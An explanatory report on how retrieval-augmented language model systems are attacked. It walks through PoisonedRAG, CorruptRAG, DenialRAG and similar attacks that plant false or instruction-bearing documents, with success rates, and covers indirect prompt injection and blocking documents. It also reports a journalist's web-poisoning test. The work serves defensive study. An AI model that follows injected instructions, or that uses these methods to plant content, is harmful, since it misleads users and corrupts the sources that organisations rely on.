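# Attack surfaces of retrieval-augmented language model systems, and what access to them costs an attacker

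## How retrieval-augmented systems work and where an attacker can act

A retrieval-augmented system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies use it so that a model can answer from contracts, manuals and support tickets it never saw in training. Search services use it to answer from current web pages and cite them. This design creates a security problem because anyone who can add or edit documents can influence the answers without changing the model or the question.

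*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works on attacks, defences and testing by the point in the system where each one first acts. A second survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by whether they target accuracy, fairness or privacy, and by what the attacker has to know and be able to do.

### One question, step by step

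Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how much parental leave she can take. Earlier, a program collected the company's handbook, calendar and policy memos and split them into pieces of perhaps a few hundred words. For each piece, it computed an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The program then stored the pieces and their embeddings in a searchable index, from which the system retrieves text. This whole process is called ingestion.

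When the question arrives, a component called the retriever computes an embedding for it as well and picks the k pieces that lie closest. The generator, which is the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question, the k pieces and a standing instruction from the system's developer. In the notation of Tran and colleagues, with q for the question, D for the collection of documents, E for the embedding, σ for the measure of closeness, P for the standing instruction and F for the generator:

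R(q, D) = the k documents Dᵢ with the highest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

answer = F(q, R(q, D), P)

An attacker who can write to D can change the answer while q, P and F all stay exactly as they were.

The usual choice for σ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors, so the result depends only on their directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this invented example uses three. The question's embedding is (2, 1, 0).

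| Piece in the index | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave, current handbook | (3, 2, 1) | 0.96 |
| Sick pay | (2, 0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Holiday calendar | (1, 2, 1) | 0.73 |
| Travel expenses | (0, 1, 3) | 0.14 |

For the handbook piece, the numerator is 2×3 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 8 and the lengths are √5 and √14, so the score is 8 / (2.24 × 3.74) = 0.96. With k = 2, the generator receives the handbook piece and the one on sick pay. Now an attacker adds a planted document, a text placed so that the system will retrieve and use it, with the embedding (4, 2, 1). It scores 0.98, and the sick pay piece drops out. The generator now receives the true handbook piece and a false document. A second planted document, at (4, 2, 0), points in exactly the same direction as the question, so it scores 1.00 and the handbook piece drops out too.

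The retriever ranks documents against each other, so a planted document only has to score higher than the one currently ranked k-th. This may be easy on a subject the index barely covers. Closeness measures only what a text is about, so the retriever will surface any document that looks close to the query, whether or not it is true (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, *TriShieldRAG*, 2026).

Deployed systems are usually more elaborate. Xu and colleagues count six stages: the external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking (a second, more careful sorting of the candidates), assembly of the prompt, generation, and finally the response together with any later repair. Some systems have no index of their own for part of their work. An agent, meaning a language model that can call software tools, may look things up through an e-mail or file service while it answers. MITRE's *AI Agent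 Tool Data Poisoning* covers this case: the attacker puts the document where the tool will find it. (MITRE is an American non-profit; its ATLAS catalogue lists techniques for attacking AI systems.)

### Training as another place to write

The generator is trained in stages, and each stage gives an attacker another place to insert text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. The retriever's embedding model is also trained.

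OWASP's widely used list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. Another entry, on poisoning, lists pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data as targets. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, adds preference data.

Training-data poisoning puts text into the model's training data so that it affects the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A planted document, by contrast, affects the system only when the retriever fetches it, and an operator who finds it can delete it, which nobody can do with a sentence the model has already been trained on.

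One form of training-data poisoning produces a backdoor, behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers also use the word more loosely, as when Tran and colleagues describe "test-time" backdoors, in which the attacker changes no model but plants documents that the retriever fetches only if the question contains a certain phrase. Their training-time examples fit the narrower definition. In TrojanRAG, the attacker trains a compromised retriever that answers triggered questions with the attacker's documents, and in BALD, the attacker fine-tunes the generator so that a trigger inside a retrieved text sets off unsafe behaviour. An attacker needs only a way to add text to plant phrase-triggered documents, but needs control over a model, or over the data from which somebody else will train one, to create a trained backdoor.

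A single public web page can reach a model through both training and retrieval, since a crawler may collect it for a pretraining corpus in the same month that a search service indexes it.

### The entry points

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attack can damage, and Xu and colleagues apply them to retrieval. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chooses. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. An attack on confidentiality lets the attacker infer or extract protected documents.

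| Entry point | What an attacker does there | Who can normally reach it | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Adds or edits a web page, e-mail, ticket or file | Anyone, for open web pages; staff, customers and correspondents, for private stores | Integrity, availability |
| Ingestion | Hides text that the parser reads and people do not see; alters the collecting program | Indirectly, whoever supplies files; directly, engineers and service accounts | Integrity, availability |
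| Index | Adds, changes, deletes or copies stored pieces and embeddings | Administrators, service accounts, sometimes other tenants of a shared store | Integrity, availability, confidentiality |
| Retriever | Replaces or retrains the embedding model; changes the ranking | Developers, operators, the publisher of a downloaded model | Integrity, availability, confidentiality |
| Generator | Poisons training data or tampers with the weights | The model's developer; contributors of training text | Integrity, availability, confidentiality |
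| Memory | Gets an assistant to store a false fact or an instruction | The user; outsiders whose text the assistant reads | Integrity, availability, confidentiality |
| Query interface | Asks questions that draw out documents or reveal their presence | Any user | Mainly confidentiality |

The column on who can reach each point describes the normal case, but configurations vary a good deal. For example, Mohanty and colleagues point out that FAISS, a common software library for searching an index by similarity, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The surrounding system has to provide that control, and it may not. OWASP warns that when several customers or departments share one vector database, one group's material may appear in answers to another's questions, even without an attacker.

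Memory is the store of notes that an assistant keeps about a user or an earlier conversation, and the system feeds those notes to the generator much as it does retrieved documents. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes how an attacker can prompt a model to add instructions or preferences to memory, with lasting effects on its behaviour. The generator appears in the confidentiality column because of a fine-tuning backdoor, reported by Tran and colleagues, that leaked chosen retrieved documents with a success rate of up to 94%. An attacker at the query interface does not need to plant anything. According to MITRE's *RAG Databases*, the store behind that interface can include most of an organisation's internal documents.

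Most published attacks begin at the source. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues counted, 42 cover attacks before retrieval, 5 during it and 1 after it, while 16 cover the extraction of private content. Of the 56 defence papers, 4 cover protecting documents before retrieval, 12 hardening retrieval, 21 the generator's handling of retrieved content, and 19 controlling access and disclosure. The imbalance looks real, but the exact figures depend partly on a coding rule. Xu and colleagues count each paper once, at the first point where its attack or defence acts, so an attack that plants a document containing hidden commands counts as an attack on the source even if all the damage happens in the generator. Indirect prompt injection, in which the generator follows instructions hidden in retrieved content as if its user had given them, is therefore much more common than the single post-retrieval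 paper suggests. The counts also reflect what researchers find interesting, which may differ from what criminals do.

The OWASP list is a little better for that, because the current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, draws on recorded incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new list ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a vendor's summary, reports that the incident collection contains 7,714 cases from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. It also describes the scope of the vector entry as unchanged from 2025.

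Ninth place is little reassurance, because attacks through retrieval are spread over several entries. OWASP's example of poisoning under the vector heading is a job application with invisible text that tells the screening system to recommend the candidate, which is also a prompt injection. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in products, so a false paragraph in a company wiki probably never gets an entry.

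### Outsider, stolen credential, insider

The same false text can reach the same index by the hand of three quite different people.

An outsider can poison the document collection without an account inside the organisation by using a channel that is already open, such as a public page, an upload form, or an e-mail address whose messages the system ingests. Tran and colleagues describe the realistic version as insert-only access, meaning the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. The attacker may know only what the retriever and the generator return (black-box access) or may know everything about them, including their weights (white-box access). Even an outsider can get white-box knowledge at no cost if the operator uses an embedding model that anyone can download.

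An attacker usually needs to find out which sources a system retrieves from, because text planted anywhere else has no effect. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* describes doing this by reading the system's public documentation or by asking it questions and noting which sources it refers to. The citations that help users check answers therefore also help an attacker choose where to plant text.

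Laboratory studies often reduce all of this to one assumption. Mohanty and colleagues tested an outsider who knows the target question and has write access to the document collection. They call this realistic because anyone who can edit a shared wiki fits the description. That is right for an open wiki, but with a company's internal wiki, the hard part for an outsider is gaining edit access. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* distinguishes more carefully between content that arrives through "cyber access" and content that arrives through abuse of the ingestion process.

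Credential compromise is an outsider's use of a stolen password, key or token to act as a legitimate user or service. The access gained depends on the credential. An ordinary employee's login may open a few shared folders, while the ingestion service's key may let an attacker read, overwrite and delete anything in the index. Retrieval systems can also leak credentials themselves. MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* describes passwords in internal documents that are indexed by accident and returned in response to a query. An attacker who can only query the system may therefore obtain a credential that allows them to change the index.

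An insider, a person who misuses access that the organisation gave them, can alter or remove the true document, which insert-only outsiders cannot do. In the parental-leave example, an insider who deletes the handbook piece leaves nothing to contradict the planted one. An insider also doesn't need to plant anything conspicuous. Mohanty and colleagues contrast their own attacker with the insiders studied in RAGShield, who change a single figure in a genuine document, such as raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edited document's embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original's. A defence that looks for odd embeddings will not detect the edit, and the retriever will keep fetching the page as before.

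The change log also differs between these cases. When an insider acts, it records the change under the insider's named account. When an attacker uses compromised credentials, it records the change under the account owner's name instead of the attacker's. When an outsider poisons the data, it may show only that the nightly ingestion ran as usual.

### Cost, detectability and persistence

In this report, the cost of an attack is the money, time and access it requires. Access is counted separately from money because an attacker can sometimes substitute one for the other. An insider pays nothing for a login but risks dismissal and prosecution, while an outsider may pay a broker for stolen credentials. The report also separates what it takes to get in from what it takes to add each further document. Somebody with write access can typically add the fiftieth text about as easily as the first, whereas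 an outsider who needs fifty separate websites to publish something faces the same obstacle at each one.

Detectability is how likely someone is to notice an attack, and how soon. It can only be assessed for a particular observer. A filter that compares embeddings is very unlikely to catch the changed tax figure, but anyone who reads the document's version history will easily see it. An editor who watches a web page, a screening program at ingestion, an auditor of the index and the employee who reads the answer each have their own chance of catching a given text. For an automatic filter, the share of planted documents it catches is meaningful only alongside the share of legitimate documents it wrongly flags, because a filter that rejects everything catches every attack.

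Persistence here means how long the effect lasts after the attacker stops, and what it takes to remove it. MITRE uses the word for the techniques an adversary uses to keep a foothold through restarts and changed passwords, with poisoned training data as one example. The effect on answers can outlast the foothold or end before it. An attacker who loses a stolen account the next morning may leave a document in the index for a year. Reverting a web page prevents indexes from taking new copies of the attacker's text, but the old copy stays in every index that has not refreshed. Deleting the indexed copy may still not be enough, because, as Mohanty and colleagues note, a poisoned answer persists in a system that caches answers even after the document behind it is gone.

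The three measures are comparable across attacks only if the attacks have the same effect. If one attack changes the answer to a single question and another shifts every answer about a company, it isn't useful to compare how much each requires of the attacker. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers consider attacks with such broad aims, over questions or records the attacker does not know in advance, compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers.

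### A chain of three probabilities

For a planted document to change the answer to a particular question, three things must happen in turn. The text must enter the index, the retriever must fetch it, and the generator must use it:

P(effect) = P(text enters the index) × P(retrieved, given indexed) × P(used in the answer, given retrieved)

Call them the entry, retrieval and use probabilities. Experiments usually measure only part of this product. Their common yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the attack produced the attacker's intended result. Mohanty and colleagues write it as

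ASR = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1[a(q) = w_q]

where Q is the set of test questions, a(q) the system's answer, w_q the wrong answer that the attacker wanted, and the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. In the usual experiment the researchers put the planted texts into the collection themselves. The entry probability is then 1 by construction.

The best-known figure in the field comes from PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded on 97% of one set of questions. Xu and colleagues note that this result assumes write access to the collection, with five planted passages for each question. The 97% therefore estimates how often, given that access, the planted passages are both retrieved and used in one laboratory set-up. The rate changes with the set-up. Mohanty and colleagues tested the same released texts with a different retriever and different generators, over the full collection of 2.68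 million passages, and the attack succeeded against an undefended system 79% of the time.

The entry probability can swamp all of that. The following values are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Case | Entry | Retrieval | Use | P(effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider edits a closely watched public page | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.009 |
| Outsider sends a file to a mailbox the system ingests | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
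| Holder of a key that writes to the index | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The attacks through the watched page and the stolen key use the same text, which is equally likely to be retrieved and used by the generator in both cases. A laboratory test would therefore report the same success rate for both, about 86%, even though the stolen-key attack works roughly a hundred times as often. If the attacker using the public page improved the wording until the generator always used it, the overall probability of success would rise only from 0.0086 to 0.0090. Choosing a page watched half as closely, so that the probability of entry rose from 0.01 to 0.02, would double the overall probability.

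Even if the product is small, an attack can be likely to succeed when each attempt takes almost no money or effort. A hundred independent tries at 0.0086 each give about a 58% chance that at least one succeeds. Attempts are rarely independent, though, because an editor who catches one false edit tends to look for related ones and block the account. Detectability therefore matters because being caught lowers the entry probability of every later attempt. Persistence matters because the chain gives the chance of an effect on only one question, asked while the text is in place, and users ask far more questions in a year than in an afternoon.

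With small changes, the chain also fits some of the other entry points. For training-data poisoning, the text must get into the training set, the model must learn from it, and the learned behaviour must appear in an answer. Tampering with the retriever raises the probability of retrieval without changing the probability of entry. The chain does not fit attacks that extract documents through the query interface, because the attacker plants nothing and information flows out of the system rather than into it.

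Of the three probabilities, entry has the least evidence. Vectra AI reports that no analyst or survey source it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens. A researcher can measure retrieval and use on a laptop with a public question set. Entry is harder to measure because it depends on editors, mail filters and default settings. These affect whether a false paragraph survives on a watched page until the next crawl, or whether a stranger's attachment ends up in a company's index.

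## How a planted document changes an answer

Once a planted document is in the index, however hard it was to get there, retrieval and use decide whether it changes an answer.

### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) turns these two links into conditions that the attacker's text has to meet. Here t is that text, q is the question the attacker has chosen, and w_q is the wrong answer the attacker wants. As before, R(q, D) is the set of k documents retrieved from the collection D, F is the generator, and P is the developer's standing instruction.

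Retrieval condition: t ∈ R(q, D ∪ {t})

Generation condition: F(q, {t}, P) = w_q

The first condition is that t ranks among the k documents closest to the question. The second is that the generator gives the wrong answer when t is the only document it receives. In a real system, the generator also receives other documents, some of which probably contain the right answer. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others. This is a rule of thumb, and much of the later research tests how well it holds.

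A planted document has to be retrieved and then lead the model to the wrong answer, and text that helps with one can fail at the other. A copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer. In one test, Zou and colleagues planted five such copies for each question. The copies filled all five places but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Strings of random characters, tuned to have the right embedding, ranked almost as well and succeeded 1% of the time. When they planted false passages with nothing added to attract the retriever, only about half of the passages reached the top five, but the attack succeeded on 69% of questions.

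PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. The first is a false passage of about 30 words, written by a language model. The attacker checks that a model given only this passage returns the wrong answer, and requests a new passage if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average. The second piece is meant to get the combined text retrieved. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and uses the question itself because it is the closest match to what the user will ask. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's weights to adjust the wording until the combined text's embedding is closer to the question's embedding. This took about 26 seconds per text.

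The main test used 100 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions (2.7 million passages) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8.8 million) draws on the web. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question and set k to 5. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions, respectively, and the white-box attack on 97%, 94% and 90%. Knowing the retriever's weights did not help the attacker overall, perhaps because the tuning slightly garbled the text. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret is therefore unlikely to provide much protection.

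The usual summary, that five texts among millions change about 90% of answers, accurately describes past results with PaLM 2, GPT-4 and other models of that generation. The set-up also favoured the attacker, who planted five texts when the system retrieved five passages. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's, so the generator received almost no true evidence. The system answered only 70% of those questions correctly before the attack, so some of the answers the attack changed were already wrong.

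### One planted passage against four true ones

In the example of the employee who asks about parental leave, suppose k is now 5 and five passages in the index give the correct figure of sixteen weeks: the handbook, a manager's guide, a list of common questions, an onboarding slide and a newsletter. Their similarity scores range from 0.96 down to 0.85. A planted passage that gives the figure as eight weeks and scores 0.86 pushes out the newsletter. The generator now receives four passages with the correct figure and one with the false figure.

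What it does next depends on how it weighs them. As a rough model, let each true passage count 1, each planted passage count v, and each off-topic passage count nothing. With m planted and n true passages among the k:

P(wrong answer) = m × v / (m × v + n)

When v is 1, all relevant passages influence the generator equally, and when v is 9, the planted passage is much more persuasive than an ordinary one. Both values are invented, and real generators don't work by such a formula, but the formula helps separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their wording.

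| k | Planted | True | Off-topic | Wrong answer, v = 1 | Wrong answer, v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 69% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 82% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 93% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 69% |

A single plainly worded planted passage usually fails to change the answer when four others oppose it, so the attacker needs more copies. If the passage is worded persuasively, one copy succeeds more often than not, and extra copies add less. Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, helps the defender only if the additional passages contain the truth. Off-topic passages, as in the last row, make no difference.

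The second row is probably closer to an ordinary public collection than the first. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 queries from Natural Questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. A company with one authoritative handbook page and little else on the subject may be even worse off.

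Zou and colleagues planted five texts and found that the attack's success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages, because the additional passages were clean. When the system retrieved five passages, the success rate was very high if more than three were planted and lower if only one or two were.

### From five documents to one

An attacker may be able to edit one page but not five, so later researchers tested how well attacks work with a single document. Zhang and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, and its black-box version succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the collection and on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98% with one text on the same models.

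CorruptRAG improves on PoisonedRAG by discrediting the true passages. PoisonedRAG's passage states the wrong answer and leaves the generator to resolve the contradiction. CorruptRAG's text also mentions the right answer, but presents it as out of date. The four passages that say sixteen weeks then no longer count against the planted one, because old documents would be expected to say that. In the rough model above, the attack lowers the weight of the true passages as well as raising the weight of the planted one. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues found about the same success at every k from 5 to 30. The attacker has to know the right answer as well as the question, but can usually get it by asking the system.

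*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes an attack that plants one passage of at most 100 words. The passage names the right answer, rejects it, and claims to explain how earlier sources came to make the mistake. The attacker again knows the question and its right answer but nothing about the retriever or generator. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that naming the right answer helped the attack, although earlier attackers had reason to avoid doing so because it could cue what the model learned in training. They removed or changed parts of the passage in turn and averaged the results over four models. On Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 79% to 59% without the denial, to 65% when the denial came at the end, and to 71% when the passage denied the received answer without naming it.

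*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer story of the same kind, in which invented events overturn the old answer and several invented authorities endorse the new one. It reports success on 61% to 91% of questions with one document each. The attacker knows the question, and a language model supplies the right answer. This is the weakest evidence of the group, partly because the four target models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the indexes held between 115 and 9,139 clean passages instead of millions. The results also seem unstable. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, the main run gives 88%, while a later comparison of retrievers gives 71% with what looks like the same set-up. That 17-point difference is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack in the main run.

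Unlike the attackers above, who all know the question in advance, the attacker in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a true document on the subject, such as a medical paper, and knows nothing about the users' questions, the retriever or the generator. The attacker uses a language model to simulate six kinds of searcher, from novice to analyst, and predict what each would ask. The attacker then rewrites the document to include a false claim, works some of the predicted questions into the prose, and revises the result by testing it against stand-in models on their own computer.

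Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections of long documents, using the real users' questions only for the final test. Their success rates appear to count only the trials in which the retriever fetched the planted document, since on one collection the success rate is higher than the retrieval rate. The two have to be multiplied to get the share of questions on which the whole attack worked. With k = 5 and GPT-4o mini as the generator, the figures for a single false fact are:

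| Collection | Retrieved | Wrong answer, if retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (BioASQ) | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Recent events (TiEBe) | 100% | 75% | 75% |

On the biomedical collection, raising k to 20 increased the planted document's retrieval rate to 95%. But the additional documents diluted its influence, and the rate at which the model used it once retrieved fell to 63%. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the planted document was still both retrieved and used about 60% of the time.

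The attack is much weaker when one document has to falsify many facts at once, because a passage that is close to one cluster of questions cannot be close to all of them. For attacks on a whole document's contents, the products are only 19%, 17% and 16%.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead drops the assumption that a planted passage must work alone. Suppose one passage says that the Hamburg office grants eight weeks of parental leave, and another says that head office follows Hamburg's leave rules. Neither gives a figure for head office, but a generator that receives both will infer eight weeks. Neither passage meets Zou and colleagues' generation condition, so that condition is not strictly necessary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues planted two passages per question, with k set to 10, and report success on 88% of Natural Questions and 90% of HotpotQA questions with Gemini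 2.0 Flash. The retriever has to fetch both passages, so if each had an independent 90% chance of being retrieved, both would be retrieved only 81% of the time. The attacker also needs to query the target system while preparing the passages, to tune short endings that make them look authoritative.

| Attack | Planted texts per target | What the attacker knows | Generators tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
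| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5 | The question | Eight, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | The question and right answer | Four, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| DenialRAG | 1 | The question and right answer | Eight, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash | 31–94% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | The question | Four small Llama and Qwen models | 61–91% |
| MIRAGE, one fact | 1 | A true document on the subject | GPT-4o mini; others in transfer tests | 59–96% |
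| InceptionRAG | 2 | The question and the system's replies | Mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88–90% |

The MIRAGE row gives the products for GPT-4o mini, and the InceptionRAG row covers the two Wikipedia collections. The rates come from different indexes, questions and ways of marking answers, so the table is not a ranking of the attacks. DenialRAG's range is the widest partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the most varied set of models. They also kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which makes their test stricter.

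### False facts, instructions and refusals

The attacks described so far all plant a claim. A planted document can also contain an instruction or stop the system from answering, and these attacks work through different mechanisms.

Developers add retrieval so that a current document can override what the model learned in training. A planted passage can introduce a false fact through the same mechanism. The generator repeats the fact because it looks like the best evidence, not because the attacker instructed it to, so better evidence can still change the answer.

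In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a document. The generator receives the developer's standing instruction, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text. It is trained to follow instructions in that sequence, and it does not reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from those in a retrieved document. The planted text can therefore tell the generator to answer "eight weeks" and disregard the other passages, without having to be more persuasive than they are. An instruction unrelated to the answer could also make an assistant recommend a product or, if it can use tools, send a message.

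The retriever still has to select the passage containing the instruction, so Zou and colleagues included the target question in their injected instructions. With five planted copies, these attacks succeeded on 62% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 97% for false passages. Many of the copies did not reach the top five results. On newer models, a single direct injection ranged from the weakest attack to the strongest, depending on the model. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured success rates of 91% to 99% on GPT-5.2, 53% to 57% on GPT-5.5 and 34% to 43% on DeepSeek-V4-flash.

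Some experimental evidence supports treating the two routes separately. When Zhang and colleagues added a warning against injected instructions to the prompt in their CorruptRAG tests, the success of an injection attack fell from 78% to 63%, while CorruptRAG stayed at 92% to 94%. Such a warning doesn't help much against text that contains no instructions. The routes are harder to separate in practice, because CorruptRAG's text comments on the reliability of other documents, and the endings that InceptionRAG adds to its passages resemble system notices more than facts.

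A blocking document is meant to make the system refuse to answer. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, JammingAttack, that builds such documents for specific user questions to deny service. Developers want a system to decline when its evidence is inadequate or an answer would be unsafe, so a document that creates either impression can trigger a refusal even when the true passage is also present. The attacker does not need a plausible wrong answer, but the user can see that the system has failed, which they could not if it had confidently answered "eight weeks".

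The usual success rate counts only answers that contain the attacker's chosen claim, so it doesn't measure the damage done when planted text displaces real documents. In Zou and colleagues' test, random character strings succeeded only 1% of the time but took nearly all five places in the retrieved results. A user would have received either a refusal or an answer based on almost no real documents.

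### What raises and lowers success

The choice of retriever makes little difference when the planted text contains the question. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 95% to 97% of questions with three retrievers, and CorruptRAG on 89% to 97%. ToxicRAG, which relies on a narrative, had success rates of 68% to 79% across four retrievers. MIRAGE also works when the retriever changes. A document tuned on one embedding model reached the top five results of another in 75% of trials.

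A planted text that ranks first more often does not necessarily change more answers. In Lu and colleagues' comparison on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG had a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions, but its success rate with Llama-3-8B was 32%. ToxicRAG had one ranked first for only 47% of questions and succeeded 88% of the time. (The ranking figures are approximate because they include texts planted for other questions.) In Chen and colleagues' tests of MIRAGE, a document tuned only for retrieval was retrieved in 80% of trials, and the combined success rate for retrieval and persuasion was 49%. Tuning the document for persuasion as well lowered retrieval to 76% but raised the combined rate to 59%.

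Users rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker expects. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after planting the texts, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The drop was larger when the generator was part of an agent that searches in several steps; there the attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three collections. This may be partly because an agent writes its own search queries.

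The size of the collection seems to have almost no effect on these two links. When Zou and colleagues moved the Natural Questions test to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as many as in the original, black-box success fell only from 97% to 95%. Millions of passages about other things add no close competitors to the planted text. The collection's subject matter and style have more effect. DenialRAG scored lowest or tied for lowest on MS-MARCO with all eight models.

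Correct evidence protects better against a planted text that merely asserts a false answer than against one that also gives reasons to dismiss the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the correct information available to the generator, the success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%, while that of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80%. How the system combines evidence also matters. RobustRAG, a defence that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, splits the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and takes a vote. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it cut DenialRAG's success rate from 89% to 17%, close to the 20% in the first row of the rough model, where every passage counts equally. A planted passage cannot discredit passages that the generator reads separately. The protection was weaker on HotpotQA, where some attacks still succeeded more than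 40% of the time.

A standing instruction to be sceptical of retrieved text can make a large difference, but only with some models. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested such a prompt. On Natural Questions with GPT-5.2, direct injection fell from 92% to 16% and DenialRAG from 69% to 19%. With Mistral-7B, DenialRAG fell only from 89% to 86%. A small model may not be able to follow the instruction.

The evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from Zhurekbay and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. InceptionRAG's list of models includes Qwen-3.5-plus, but its main results are for the older Gemini. The table shows Zhurekbay and colleagues' attack success rates with one planted document and no defence, and includes GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for comparison. Each cell gives the rates for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

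| Generator | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25% | 44 / 57 / 36% | 55 / 61 / 41% | 41 / 59 / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40% | 82 / 91 / 80% | 69 / 77 / 62% | 92 / 99 / 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30% | 76 / 91 / 69% | 44 / 44 / 31% | 54 / 57 / 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35% | 60 / 49 / 46% | 60 / 49 / 48% | 34 / 35 / 43% |

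An attacker who chose the best of these methods would still have changed roughly half to nine-tenths of the answers on the two newest models. Resistance does not improve steadily with newer releases. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, resisted every one of these attacks better than GPT-5.2 did. InceptionRAG reports that larger models are more vulnerable to its attack, because a model has to reason well to connect the two passages. A defender who tests one attack on one model therefore learns little about other models or attacks.

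The exact percentages are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reported that the rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded with GPT-4o on 85%, 89% and 88% of questions in three collections. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran that version on the same collections, also with one document, k = 5 and a Contriever retriever, and got 44%, 57% and 36%. Their stricter choice of questions may explain some of the gap, and differences in the prompt or the wording of the planted texts may explain more. Neither paper establishes the cause, so a success rate from a single study could easily be off by tens of percentage points for a system that appears similar.

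## Planting text in public web sources

Services such as Perplexity, ChatGPT's search function and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above Google's results) search the live web. Anyone who can publish on a site that these services search can therefore plant a document in their sources without access to the services themselves. An attacker may need only an account on such a site.

Write access of this kind is cheap but weak. The site has to accept the text and leave it up, and a crawler has to collect it. The page then competes with everything else on the web about its subject. (A later section covers public comments that reach training data.)

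### One invented contest

*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a February 2026 article by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, describes a test that took him about 20 minutes. He wrote a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

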